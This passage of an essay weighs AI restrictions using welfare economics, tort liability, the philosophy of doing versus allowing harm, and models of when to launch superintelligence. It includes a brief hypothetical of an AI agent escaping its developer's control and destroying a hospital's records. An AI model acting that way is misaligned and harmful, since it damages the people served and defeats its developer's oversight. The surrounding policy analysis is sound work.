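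Let these unpaid benefits be worth $15 billion. The project's total value is now

10 + 15 − 20 = $5 billion

and it should go ahead. A $20 billion tax would still stop it, because the developer and its customers receive only $10 billion. Pigou's reasoning calls for a $15 billion bounty alongside the tax, which leaves a net charge of $5 billion that the developer could afford. A government that taxes the danger and ignores the spillover will stop some projects that are worth having, and so will a ban based on the same lopsided count.

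American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, according to Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). At that rate, the project's $10 billion shortfall equals 1,000 lives. If faster research saved more than 1,000 lives beyond those the developer's customers had paid for, stopping the project would do more harm than good. A breakthrough against a disease as common as cancer could easily save that many.

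This makes patients a harder case for restriction than users. Users were buying a product at a price that left out the danger, while the patient was not buying it at all, and her gain is missing from the market figures a regulator would look at first. Her years of life belong in the total, even though her drug would also come from a project that endangers others and it is debatable whether delaying it harms her or merely fails to help her.

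Supporters of restriction can answer that a $20 trillion disaster is much smaller than the one they fear. If the 0.1% were a chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million deaths, and the project would have to save about that many patients to offset it. Supporters can also propose a subsidy for safer medical research, so that patients lose less. Pigou suggested something similar for factory work around the time of childbirth. He thought such work often damaged children's health, but he wanted any prohibition to come with relief for the families it would impoverish.

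### Winners who could pay the losers

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any AI restriction meets this standard. Suppose the $10 billion in the original example, which leaves out the unpaid benefits, goes to 50 million users. Stopping the project would cost each user $200. The $20 billion of safety, spread evenly over eight billion people, is worth $2.50 each. Users would be worse off, so stopping the project is not a Pareto improvement. Allowing it isn't one either, because everyone who doesn't use the product would bear a risk and get nothing in return.

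The Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is easier to pass. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and come out ahead. Stopping the project passes if the winners gain $20 billion and the losers lose $10 billion. It fails if the losers also lose $15 billion of unpaid benefits, because their losses then total $25 billion. The test does not require the winners to pay anyone, and whether they should is a separate question of justice.

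Money is also an uneven measure of what people stand to lose. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, note that what someone will pay for silence, or for the right to make noise, depends on how rich that person is. A wealthy subscriber might pay more for a slightly better chatbot than a poor farmer could pay for a treatment that would save his life, and a Kaldor–Hicks calculation based on willingness to pay would then favour the subscriber. The flat $10 million per life avoids this problem, but a regulator who uses it is making a moral choice.

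### Three ways to protect an entitlement

When two interests conflict, the law must first decide whose interest prevails. Calabresi and Melamed call the winner's position an entitlement and describe three ways to protect it.

- Under a **property rule**, nobody can take the entitlement without buying it at a price its holder accepts. If each person had such a right to be free of AI risk, a developer would need eight billion signatures, and a single refusal would stop it.
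- Under a **liability rule**, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price that a court or agency sets. The developer could go ahead but would owe damages for the harm it caused.
- Under an **inalienability rule**, even a willing holder may not sell. A government could not accept a payment from a laboratory in return for letting it endanger the country's citizens.

Liability rules exist largely because property rules let people hold out. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a plot at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, yet the sale may fail because each owner demands a share of the extra $2 million. If the state sets the price and compels the sale, the town gets its park, but an owner who loves her land may receive less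 than it is worth to her.

Either developers or the public can hold the entitlement. If developers had a property right to proceed, the public would have to buy them out, and most people would wait for others to contribute. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that lawyers had overlooked another option, in which the public may stop a polluter but must compensate it. In their example, a factory burns cheap coal, pollutes a rich neighbourhood and employs poor workers. Under this rule, the rich residents pay for cleaner coal and the workers keep their jobs.

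That solution would work less well for AI. The factory keeps operating, so its workers benefit from the payment. But if a laboratory took money to halt a project, the patients who had hoped for its results would get nothing unless the law gave them a share.

Calabresi and Melamed also explain when a ban is better than a price. If so many people would suffer that nobody could afford the correct charge, it is wasteful to set up a system to calculate and collect it. The original $10 billion project seems to be such a case. But they assume that the harm clearly exceeds the benefit. When the probability of disaster is disputed, a ban imposes an answer, while a charge at least lets the developer prove that the project is worth its risk.

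### When no firm could pay

Liability seems to offer a way out of that dispute. The government needn't estimate the risk or know how to make AI safe, because it only has to make companies pay when something goes wrong, so that they take care beforehand. Weil favours liability for this reason, and told AXRP that even the leading laboratories don't yet know how to build safe systems and that he wants them to have the incentive to find out. Delays would still harm users and patients. If a company thought that releasing a system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would want it to wait six months for better tools.

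For a catastrophe, though, ordinary damages give too weak an incentive. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most $100 billion, insurance included. Its expected liability for the disaster would be

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

which is one two-hundredth of the expected harm. It would go ahead for the sake of $10 billion. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, Weil wrote in Noema, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets. And after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue.

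Insurance raises the limit only a little. As Weil understands it, current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion, a thousandth of the loss in the example. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), frontier companies could insure one another through a mutual or sell catastrophe bonds to investors, who would lose their money if the disaster occurred. The state could cover the rest, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the public would then bear the losses while the companies kept the profits.

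Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to collect earlier. Imagine that an AI agent escapes its developer's control and destroys a hospital's records, causing $50 million of damage, and that the same failure could have ended in catastrophe. The hospital would recover its $50 million. The court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's loss, to charge the company for the far greater harm it had risked. In a simplified version, if the expected catastrophic harm is *E* and the chance of a near miss that reaches court is *q*, the punitive award should be

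*D* = *E*/*q*

so that the company expects to pay *E* on average. With *E* at $20 billion and an even chance of a near miss, *D* is $40 billion. If the chance is 1%, *D* is $2 trillion, which the company cannot pay either. A company with $100 billion faces the full incentive only if *q* is at least 20%.

The proposal therefore depends on smaller accidents occurring before a catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when such warning shots are unlikely. Liability also cannot make one laboratory pay for the recklessness of rivals that speed up to catch it. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would limit this by concentrating punitive damages on accidents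 whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A jury would have to judge that connection from the testimony of opposing experts. Weil thinks juries need only be right on average, which is reasonable if they make many such awards, but a company may face just one or two.

Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such punitive damages might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. American courts limit the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages and award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. He also fears that companies would consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

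Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, in proportion to the risk. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. Under certain conditions this makes honesty the best strategy, though honest experts can still be wrong. Trout says the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. It has the advantage of working without a near miss or a court that survives the catastrophe.

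Trout's fee, like Weil's punitive damages, would charge the developer for the danger it creates but give it no credit for the patients it would save. In the example with $15 billion of unpaid benefits, a perfectly working version of either scheme would stop a project worth $5 billion to society unless the government also paid the bounty. Trout would instead spend the fees on safety research, which might lower later fees enough for such a project to go ahead, though perhaps too late for some of the patients.

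## Whether delaying a cure harms the patient

In 2026 Nick Bostrom published a paper on how soon people now alive should want superintelligence, and its readers argued about the word "harm". One reader, a critic of restrictions, had written that pausing AI development would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. The critic argued that anyone who stops researchers from finding a cure in time has harmed the patient who dies, and that calling her loss a forgone benefit makes no difference to her.

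A defender of restrictions replied that patients sue the factory whose carcinogen gave them cancer, not the scientist who retired a year short of discovering a cure or the agency that rejected the grant application. The critic answered that if a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient. In the critic's view, a government that forces AI companies to slow down does the same, whereas the retired scientist only declined to help.

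The defender didn't think force was what separated harming from failing to help. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the strangers the scientist might have cured, because they have no right to the results of that future work unless the public has already paid for it. The defender conceded that a person who dies suffers a harm, but held the disease responsible for it, not the regulator. Talk of regulation "causing harm" holds regulators to an unfairly high standard, since people demand a better excuse for harming someone than for failing to help. The defender would accept "cost", the word Bostrom seems to prefer.

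The point about lawsuits proves little, since a patient could lose in court simply because she can't show when the drug would have arrived. The fact that the disease killed her doesn't settle much either. If a man has a heart attack and dies after a stranger blocks his ambulance, the heart attack killed him, but the stranger still harmed him. The defender is right, though, that the choice of word affects how much justification people demand.

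The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the harshest form of the critic's charge in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He claimed that AI can save lives "if we let it", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported his further claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that blocking the AI that would have prevented them is "a form of murder". In a second article, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end. That is a fair reply, because anyone who counts a delayed cure as murder must judge a company that recklessly builds a lethal system at least as severely.

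Andreessen's charge of murder is too strong for other reasons. Legislators who slow AI to prevent a catastrophe don't intend any patient to die. His words also seem to cover a company that chooses to slow down, which would make its caution murder. The philosopher Philippa Foot observed in *Killing and Letting Die* that we don't think keeping money for a winter coat, rather than giving it to charity, is as bad as murdering someone for the price of the coat. But a restriction can harm patients without being murder, so the critic's milder claim needs a separate answer.

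### Who started the fatal sequence

Most people accept that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot explained the difference by asking who started or sustained the "fatal sequence", the chain of events that leads to someone's death. She imagined a rescuer driving a jeep to save five people from the tide. The rescuer may leave another person to die elsewhere, because the five would die if the rescuer stopped to help. But if someone is trapped on a narrow road and in no danger except from the jeep, the rescuer may not drive over him to reach the five. One person would die and five would live in both cases, but the rescuer would start the fatal sequence only in the second.

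Foot connected this with the difference between rights against interference, which give others a negative duty to leave you alone, and rights to goods or services, which give someone a positive duty to provide them. She thought that interfering with people typically takes more justification than withholding help.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she classed starting a harmful sequence of events, or sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm. She classed failing to stop such a sequence, or removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, as allowing harm.

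This favours the defender of AI restrictions. No regulator started the patient's cancer, and a law that slows AI only allows it to continue by delaying a cure. But by the same reasoning, a driver who blocks an ambulance by parking across the road merely allows the passenger to die. Allowing a death can be very wrong, and Foot thought leaving a child to drown in a bathtub was as bad as pushing the child under. Still, the driver seems to have done something worse than failing to help.

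### Taking away someone else's net

Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, examined cases in which someone removes life-saving aid or protection. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, describes one of his pairs. A man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put up. In one version his enemy takes the net away. In the other, the firefighter moves it to catch two people who are jumping from another building. McMahan holds that the enemy does harm while the firefighter only allows it. On his account, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if two conditions hold:

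- The person who removes the barrier also provided it.
- The barrier either isn't working yet or needs that person's continued effort.

The enemy's malice might explain why we judge him harshly, so Fiona Woollard imagines a private citizen who takes a net to save his wife. She thinks that if the net is his own, he merely allows the jumper to die and may do so, but if it belongs to the jumper, he does harm and acts wrongly. His motive is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from who owns the net.

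Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, gives another example. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, whose parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard says Bob did harm, even though he never touched the boulder, because he took away Victor's own property while it was protecting him. She also notes that passing a law can be one of the links between an agent and an outcome. A government therefore can't claim that it did no harm on the grounds that it only passed a law.

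Under Woollard's test, the cancer patient has a weaker complaint than Victor, because she doesn't own a drug that nobody has invented. McMahan's test is more favourable to her, because it depends on whether the person who removes the aid also provided it, and a government that stops a company from developing a drug is obstructing somebody else's aid. But McMahan's examples involve nets and respirators already in place, and it's uncertain how far they extend to a cure that doesn't exist yet.

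Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a third category, preventing someone from being saved. He classes this as a way of doing harm and thinks it infringes a right against interference, but considers it morally on a par with letting someone die. On this view, the critic in the 2026 exchange could call the delay a harm, and the defender could deny that it needs as strong a justification as killing. Hanser adds that someone can be prevented from being saved only if help was actually coming.

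Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also have a middle category, which they call enabling harm. In an example that Woollard discusses, a cart is rolling downhill towards Bill, a rock would stop it, and Sue removes the rock. Some people say Sue harms Bill, and others say she merely allows the harm. People are more inclined to blame Sue if she knows Bill will be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland would ask her to sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid pushing the cart herself.

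That may help explain why the two readers of Bostrom's paper couldn't agree. The critic thinks the danger from AI is low, so leaving the companies alone seems to risk little, while to the defender it seems to risk a great deal. If people's judgments about who does harm depend on how much would be lost by holding back, the two will describe the same law differently even when they agree about what it does to patients.

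### Four ways to stop a rescue

Consider four decisions after which a patient dies who might have lived.

| Decision | Who provides the rescue | Whom the rescue endangers | How likely it was to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver parks across the road and blocks an ambulance | The ambulance crew | Nobody | Very likely |
| An official closes a weak bridge, so the ambulance takes a longer route | The ambulance crew | Anyone on the bridge, including the patient | Likely, unless the bridge collapses |
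| An agency refuses a research grant | The agency, with its own money | Nobody | Unlikely |
| A city forbids a chemist's experiment | The chemist | The neighbours | Uncertain |

The driver harms the patient on McMahan's and Hanser's accounts and has no excuse. The fact that another car would have blocked the road a minute later wouldn't excuse the driver. Woollard makes the same point with two assassins. The one who shoots the victim has killed him, even though the other was waiting to fire if the first hesitated.

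The official does the same thing to the patient as the driver, since both keep the ambulance from reaching the hospital in time. If the driver harms her, it is hard to see why the official doesn't. What differs is the reason for stopping the ambulance. The patient is also one of the people the official is trying to protect. Suppose that she has a 90% chance of surviving if the ambulance crosses safely, and a 50% chance if it goes the long way round. If the bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing and killing everyone on it, her chance of surviving by the direct route is

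0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The closure lowers her chance by 31 percentage points, not 40. If the bridge has a 50% chance of collapse, her chance by the direct route falls to 45%, and the closure makes her slightly safer. So no one can say whether the official made her worse off without knowing how dangerous the bridge is.

If the agency refuses the grant, it withholds its own money, which all these accounts treat as failing to help. Canceling a grant halfway through seems to be the same, because the aid came from the agency and was not yet working. A promise could change this, since Foot accepts that a promise can give someone a right to goods or services. The patient's chances also matter, because most research projects don't produce a cure and the agency can't know who would have lived if it had funded this one.

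Foot considered a case very close to the experiment, and said that we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while manufacturing a substance that would save many, even if the fumes are only a side effect. If the chemist has no right to go ahead, a city that stops him is enforcing a duty he already had towards his neighbours. The patient still dies, and the city ought to count her death as a loss. But she can't claim that the city wronged her, because she had no right to a cure whose manufacture would kill someone else.

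In Foot's example, however, the fumes are certain to kill. If the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a neighbour, we couldn't use her example to decide whether to run it, because much useful work puts bystanders in a little danger and someone has to decide how much is too much.

### Where AI restrictions fall

AI restrictions differ in the same ways. A company that paused the training of its own models would be withholding help that it would have had to provide itself, much like the agency that refuses a grant. On Frances Kamm's account of letting die, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the victim loses only the life she would have had through the agent's help, and her claim to that is weaker than her claim to what she has independently of the agent. So a patient can be angry with a company that slows down, but she can't easily say that it took something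 from her.

At the other extreme, suppose a government orders a hospital to delete a diagnostic model that runs on the hospital's own computers. The model is already protecting patients, the government didn't provide it, and using it to read scans may endanger nobody. Deleting it is much closer to taking away a net. If the hospital instead rented the model from Anthropic, and Anthropic chose to stop offering it, the result under McMahan's test would be different, because the service depended on the company's continued effort.

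A legal limit on training new models falls between the closed bridge and the forbidden experiment. The critic's comparison with the gunman is partly right, because companies want to provide the rescue and the government is stopping them. The defender's comparison with a refused grant fits badly, because the government isn't withholding anything of its own. But the surgeon in the critic's story threatens nobody except perhaps the patient. If the operation had a real chance of burning down the hospital with everyone inside, a fire officer might well be right to stop the surgeon, although the patient would still die. The critic conceded that the case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low.

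The surgeon also has a patient on the table and knows how to save her, while AI companies hope to develop cures, and Tristan Harris and others doubt they will. If AI wouldn't have produced the drug she needed in time, a slowdown didn't prevent a patient from being saved.

Legislators have a weaker excuse if they say they harmed nobody in particular because no one knows who would have lived. If a law delays a working cancer drug and 10,000 more people die as a result, those people have lost years of life, even if no doctor can say which patients they were.

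### The choice of baseline

Whether a slowdown makes a patient worse off depends on the baseline. The woman with cancer would have lived if AI had developed at full speed, so she is worse off by that comparison. But she is no worse off than she would be in a world without advanced AI, where she would also die.

A second patient has the same cancer but can live for five years on existing drugs. Under the slowdown he gets the new drug after four years and survives, though at full speed he would have had it a year and a half sooner. If the drug would take ten years without advanced AI, he would die in that world, so even slow AI saves his life. The critic compares the slowdown with full-speed development and sees a government taking medicine away from people. Someone who compares it with the world without advanced AI sees companies and governments giving patients less help than they could have.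 The two can agree on every date and still disagree about whether anybody has been harmed.

Philosophers have tried to find a baseline that doesn't depend on whose side one takes. Shelly Kagan considers asking whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. In his counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The brother refuses and the younger man starves. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne, so the test implies that the new king killed him, when he only let him die. The test works no better for governments, because nobody knows whether there would be an AI industry, let alone a new cancer drug, if the United States government had never existed.

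Alan Donagan proposed a narrower comparison, with what would have happened if the agent had not acted at that moment. On this test, a parliament that bans AI training does harm, because without its vote the drug would have come sooner. But a later parliament that leaves the ban in force seems only to allow harm, because the ban would have continued without any action by that parliament. A patient who dies in the tenth year of the ban has lost as much as one who dies in the second, so it would be odd if her complaint were weaker only because the law had become the status quo.

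One way to judge whether the slowdown harms the patient is to compare it with what would happen if everyone respected everyone else's rights. On that comparison, the slowdown harms the patient only if companies were entitled to develop AI at full speed. If the danger to bystanders is so great that they weren't, the baseline doesn't include the faster drug. This makes sense of the chemist's experiment, but it also means that nobody can prove a restriction is unjustified by calling it a harm. They would first have to show that unrestricted development was permissible, which is what the two sides disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a similar circularity in defining killing as worse than letting die.

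### What changes if it is harm

If a restriction does harm patients, the government needs a stronger justification than a slightly better total outcome. It should also look harder for ways to spare them, such as exempting medical research that adds little danger. But a critic who holds regulators to a strict rule against harming must hold developers to it too, even if they meant to cure cancer. A developer whose system kills bystanders has started a fatal sequence, which for Foot is the clearest way of doing harm.

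Warren Quinn's defence of the right against being harmed suggests that the developers need the stronger excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought that if others may injure or kill you whenever they gain more than you lose, your body isn't really yours. A slowdown leaves the patient's authority over her body intact, because nobody forces anything on her. An AI catastrophe would destroy people's bodies without their consent. Quinn's reason therefore applies more directly to the bystanders than to the patient.

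The patient's death still counts even if the restriction only withholds a benefit. James Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argued that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, and that our contrary intuitions may reflect only prejudice or selfishness. On his view, it makes no moral difference whether the delay is called "harm". Even McMahan, who worked out the distinction in detail, doubted its weight, asking in a passage collected under the heading *doing and allowing* whether the way someone acts on a single occasion can really matter more than the whole of a human life. Someone who rejects Rachels' view can still think that a government owes sick citizens more than a stranger does, as Foot thought that adults owe special care to children. Ministers who said they had only withheld a benefit would still have to explain why they withheld it.

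The word does affect how large a benefit a restriction needs. In the earlier illustration, a delay that cost one million lives broke even if it lowered the chance of killing eight billion people by 0.0125 percentage points. Suppose that preventing a rescue takes ten times as much justification as failing to provide one. The restriction would then have to lower the chance by

10 × 0.0125 = 0.125 percentage points

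The factor of ten is invented, and people who think that some rights can't be outweighed at all would reject the calculation. But it illustrates how much depends on whether we call the patient's death a harm or a withheld benefit. The choice matters only if we estimate that the slowdown lowers the risk by between 0.0125 and 0.125 percentage points. Someone who believes that it lowers the risk by a full point should support it either way, and someone who believes that it lowers the risk by a thousandth of a point should oppose it.

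## The scale argument, counting only people alive today

The scale argument usually rests in large part on the future generations that extinction would prevent. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the question is whether a slowdown would save more of them than it would let die. The answer depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much a slowdown would lower that probability, and how many deaths AI would have prevented in the meantime.

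### Published estimates of the risk

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question covered only such outcomes caused by people losing control of AI systems, the median rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way to reach such an outcome, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together. Different researchers answered each version, but the gap suggests many had no settled number in mind. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

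Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, are less worried than AI specialists. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

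Both groups answered before the systems of 2026 existed. Hubinger's figure of over 10% and Williams's of 70%, both from inside the industry, are more recent and much higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. These estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods, but mostly because people disagree. The calculations below use 10% as a convenient middle value.

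### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Suppose that *N* people are alive and that launching advanced AI now would kill all of them with probability *p*. A year's delay lowers that probability by *r*, but during the year *D* people die whom AI would have saved. Without the delay, the expected number of survivors is (1 − *p*)*N*. With it, the number is (1 − *p* + *r*)(*N* − *D*). The two are equal when

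*r* = (1 − *p*) × *D*/(*N* − *D*) ≈ (*D*/*N*)(1 − *p*)

because *D* is small compared with *N*. This is the break-even risk reduction with one refinement. The factor (1 − *p*) reflects the fact that AI can't save a patient if it kills everybody.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of 8.3 billion. If AI would have prevented every one of those deaths and *p* is 10%, then

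*r* ≈ (62 million / 8.3 billion) × 0.9 ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, 0.07 points would be enough.

| Risk without a delay | Fall needed if AI would prevent every death | Fall needed if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.74 points, more than the whole risk | 0.07 points, a fifth of the risk |
| 3% (specialists in the tournament) | 0.72 points, a quarter of the risk | 0.07 points |
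| 10% | 0.67 points, a fifteenth of the risk | 0.07 points |
| 70% (Williams) | 0.22 points | 0.02 points |

If AI would end all death, then on the superforecasters' figure a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the entire danger. On Williams's figure, removing one three-hundredth of the danger would save enough lives to make up for those lost to the delay.

The share of deaths that AI would prevent matters as much as the risk. Optimists point out that AI could supply hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, compared with tens of thousands today, so a cancer cure we might have expected in 2200 could arrive within years. Sceptics answer that researchers are often not the bottleneck. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine very quickly, and most of the wait was for trials, manufacturing and distribution. Preventing every death would also require ending ageing,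 accidents and violence, and getting existing drugs to poor people who now die without them.

A one-year delay still does harm when trials are slow, because it pushes every cure back by a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, the delay causes about half a year's worth of additional deaths in total, even if most of them occur a decade later. The toll is smaller only to the extent that ordinary medicine would have found the same cures before the delayed AI did.

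The formula counts every death equally, whether the person loses five years of life or fifty. Suppose each patient AI saves gains ten years, while each victim of a catastrophe loses forty. At a 10% risk, the fall in risk needed to justify the restrictions then shrinks from 0.67 points to about 0.17. But if AI would end ageing, the patient who dies waiting and the victim of the catastrophe both lose centuries, and the figure stays at 0.67.

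A longer pause needs a much larger fall in risk to justify it. One critic of pausing assumed that a ten-year pause would halve a risk of 2%, and that without the pause AI would prevent all of the roughly 68 million deaths a year. The pause would then result in 680 million deaths, equal to 8.3% of the people now alive, and lower the risk by one percentage point. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would fail the test. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the ten-year pause would result in the deaths of 0.83% of people and would narrowly pass.

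A supporter of caution who argued with this critic agreed that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause has to cut the risk by about one percentage point a year to be justified, but expected notably more than that. Nobody has measured how much a pause would reduce the risk, and Amodei gave no figure for what his extra year or two would achieve. Some people who want to slow AI down also admit what they might lose. One has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few years longer, but considers the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high.

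### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it.

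He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of around 0.07%, and if medicine could hold everyone's risk at that level for good, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

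(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to about 33%. If it added a single year, the limit would be 2.4%.

The high tolerance for risk therefore comes from the 1,400-year figure, which is a guess about what medicine could do. Bostrom calls it conservative because it leaves room for progress against accidents and infections, but nobody has yet stopped anyone from ageing. Comparing launching only with never launching also makes speed look better than it is, because waiting until a launch is safer may be better than either.

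### When to launch

Bostrom's next model includes the option of waiting. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 until the launch and at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks as safety research advances. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*st*), where *s* = −ln(1 − *g*). Expected years of life are then

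*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*st*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people live longest, on average, if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

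If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *p**, the starting risk below which it is best to launch at once, is 18.6%. The best time to launch is now if the starting risk is 10%, in eight months if it is 20%, and in a little over nine years if it is 50%. If research removes only 1% a year, *p** rises to 69%, so launching at once is best even at a 50% risk of killing everyone, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very fast research also favors an early launch, because the risk soon falls to a tolerable level.

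Bostrom then makes three changes to the calculation, adding each to the ones before. First, he values each future year 3% less than the year before, which makes distant centuries worth much less. Next, he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table shows how these changes affect three of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

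| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Risk aversion | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

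The middle column is fairly stable. The last column jumps from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait and back, although nothing about the technology has changed. Even the cautious-looking answers involve a great deal of danger. In the middle case with risk aversion, the launch comes after 8.4 years and still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's death rate also favours launching sooner. He sets it at 2.5% a year so that people have 40 years left on average, but the world's actual death rate is about 0.75%. If safety research removes 10% of the risk a year, using the actual rate lowers *p** from 18.6% to about 6%. A starting risk of 10% would then justify waiting almost five years instead of launching now. The lower rate would be wrong for a wait of several decades, because the people alive today would grow old and die faster, but it is much more accurate than 2.5% for decisions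 about the next few years.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady pace. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligent one exists. Then they can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore supposes that, once the system exists, its risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

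If such a system existed today with a risk of 50%, and progress slowed to 5% a year after the fast period, the best pause in this model would last 1.3 years, and the risk would fall to about 26% by the end of it. That pause is the same length as the fast period he assumed, so the result is only as reliable as that assumption. He gives reasons for expecting a burst of progress but no data on how long it would last.

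The same assumption makes reaching the finished system sooner attractive. In one scenario, the system is five years away and carries a 20% risk. If people could freely choose the speed of development, they would do best to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, coming earlier if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

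His results thus support withholding a finished model from release much more than pausing training, and they count heavily against a decades-long halt. Acting on them would also require a developer to stop when its product is most valuable and its rivals are closest. Bostrom thinks a company with a clear lead could use that lead for safety work, but he notes that current leads are a few months. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and he denies that his models alone support any particular policy.

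### Who should want to hurry

The best launch date for the average person is a poor guide for people far from average. Suppose again that research removes 10% of the risk each year. The fifty-year-old woman with cancer has about three years to live, so her *m*₀ is 1/3 and the formula gives a *p** of 76%. If she cared only about her own survival, she should want superintelligence now unless it were more than 76% likely to kill everyone. According to actuarial figures for 2019, a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45, or roughly 0.22% a year, so his *p** is only 1.4%.

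Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people do, because they have less to lose, more to gain and less time to wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average. Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and that view gives a further reason to launch earlier.

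Although the old gain most from an early launch on this arithmetic, Bostrom notes that a grandmother may favour a later one for her grandchildren's sake, and that the young may want to hurry for their grandparents. He also considers the view that life beyond about seventy adds little, which would mean that the young have far more to lose from an early launch than the old have to gain. He rejects this view because people's low opinion of extreme old age may come from the illness and loneliness that now accompany it.

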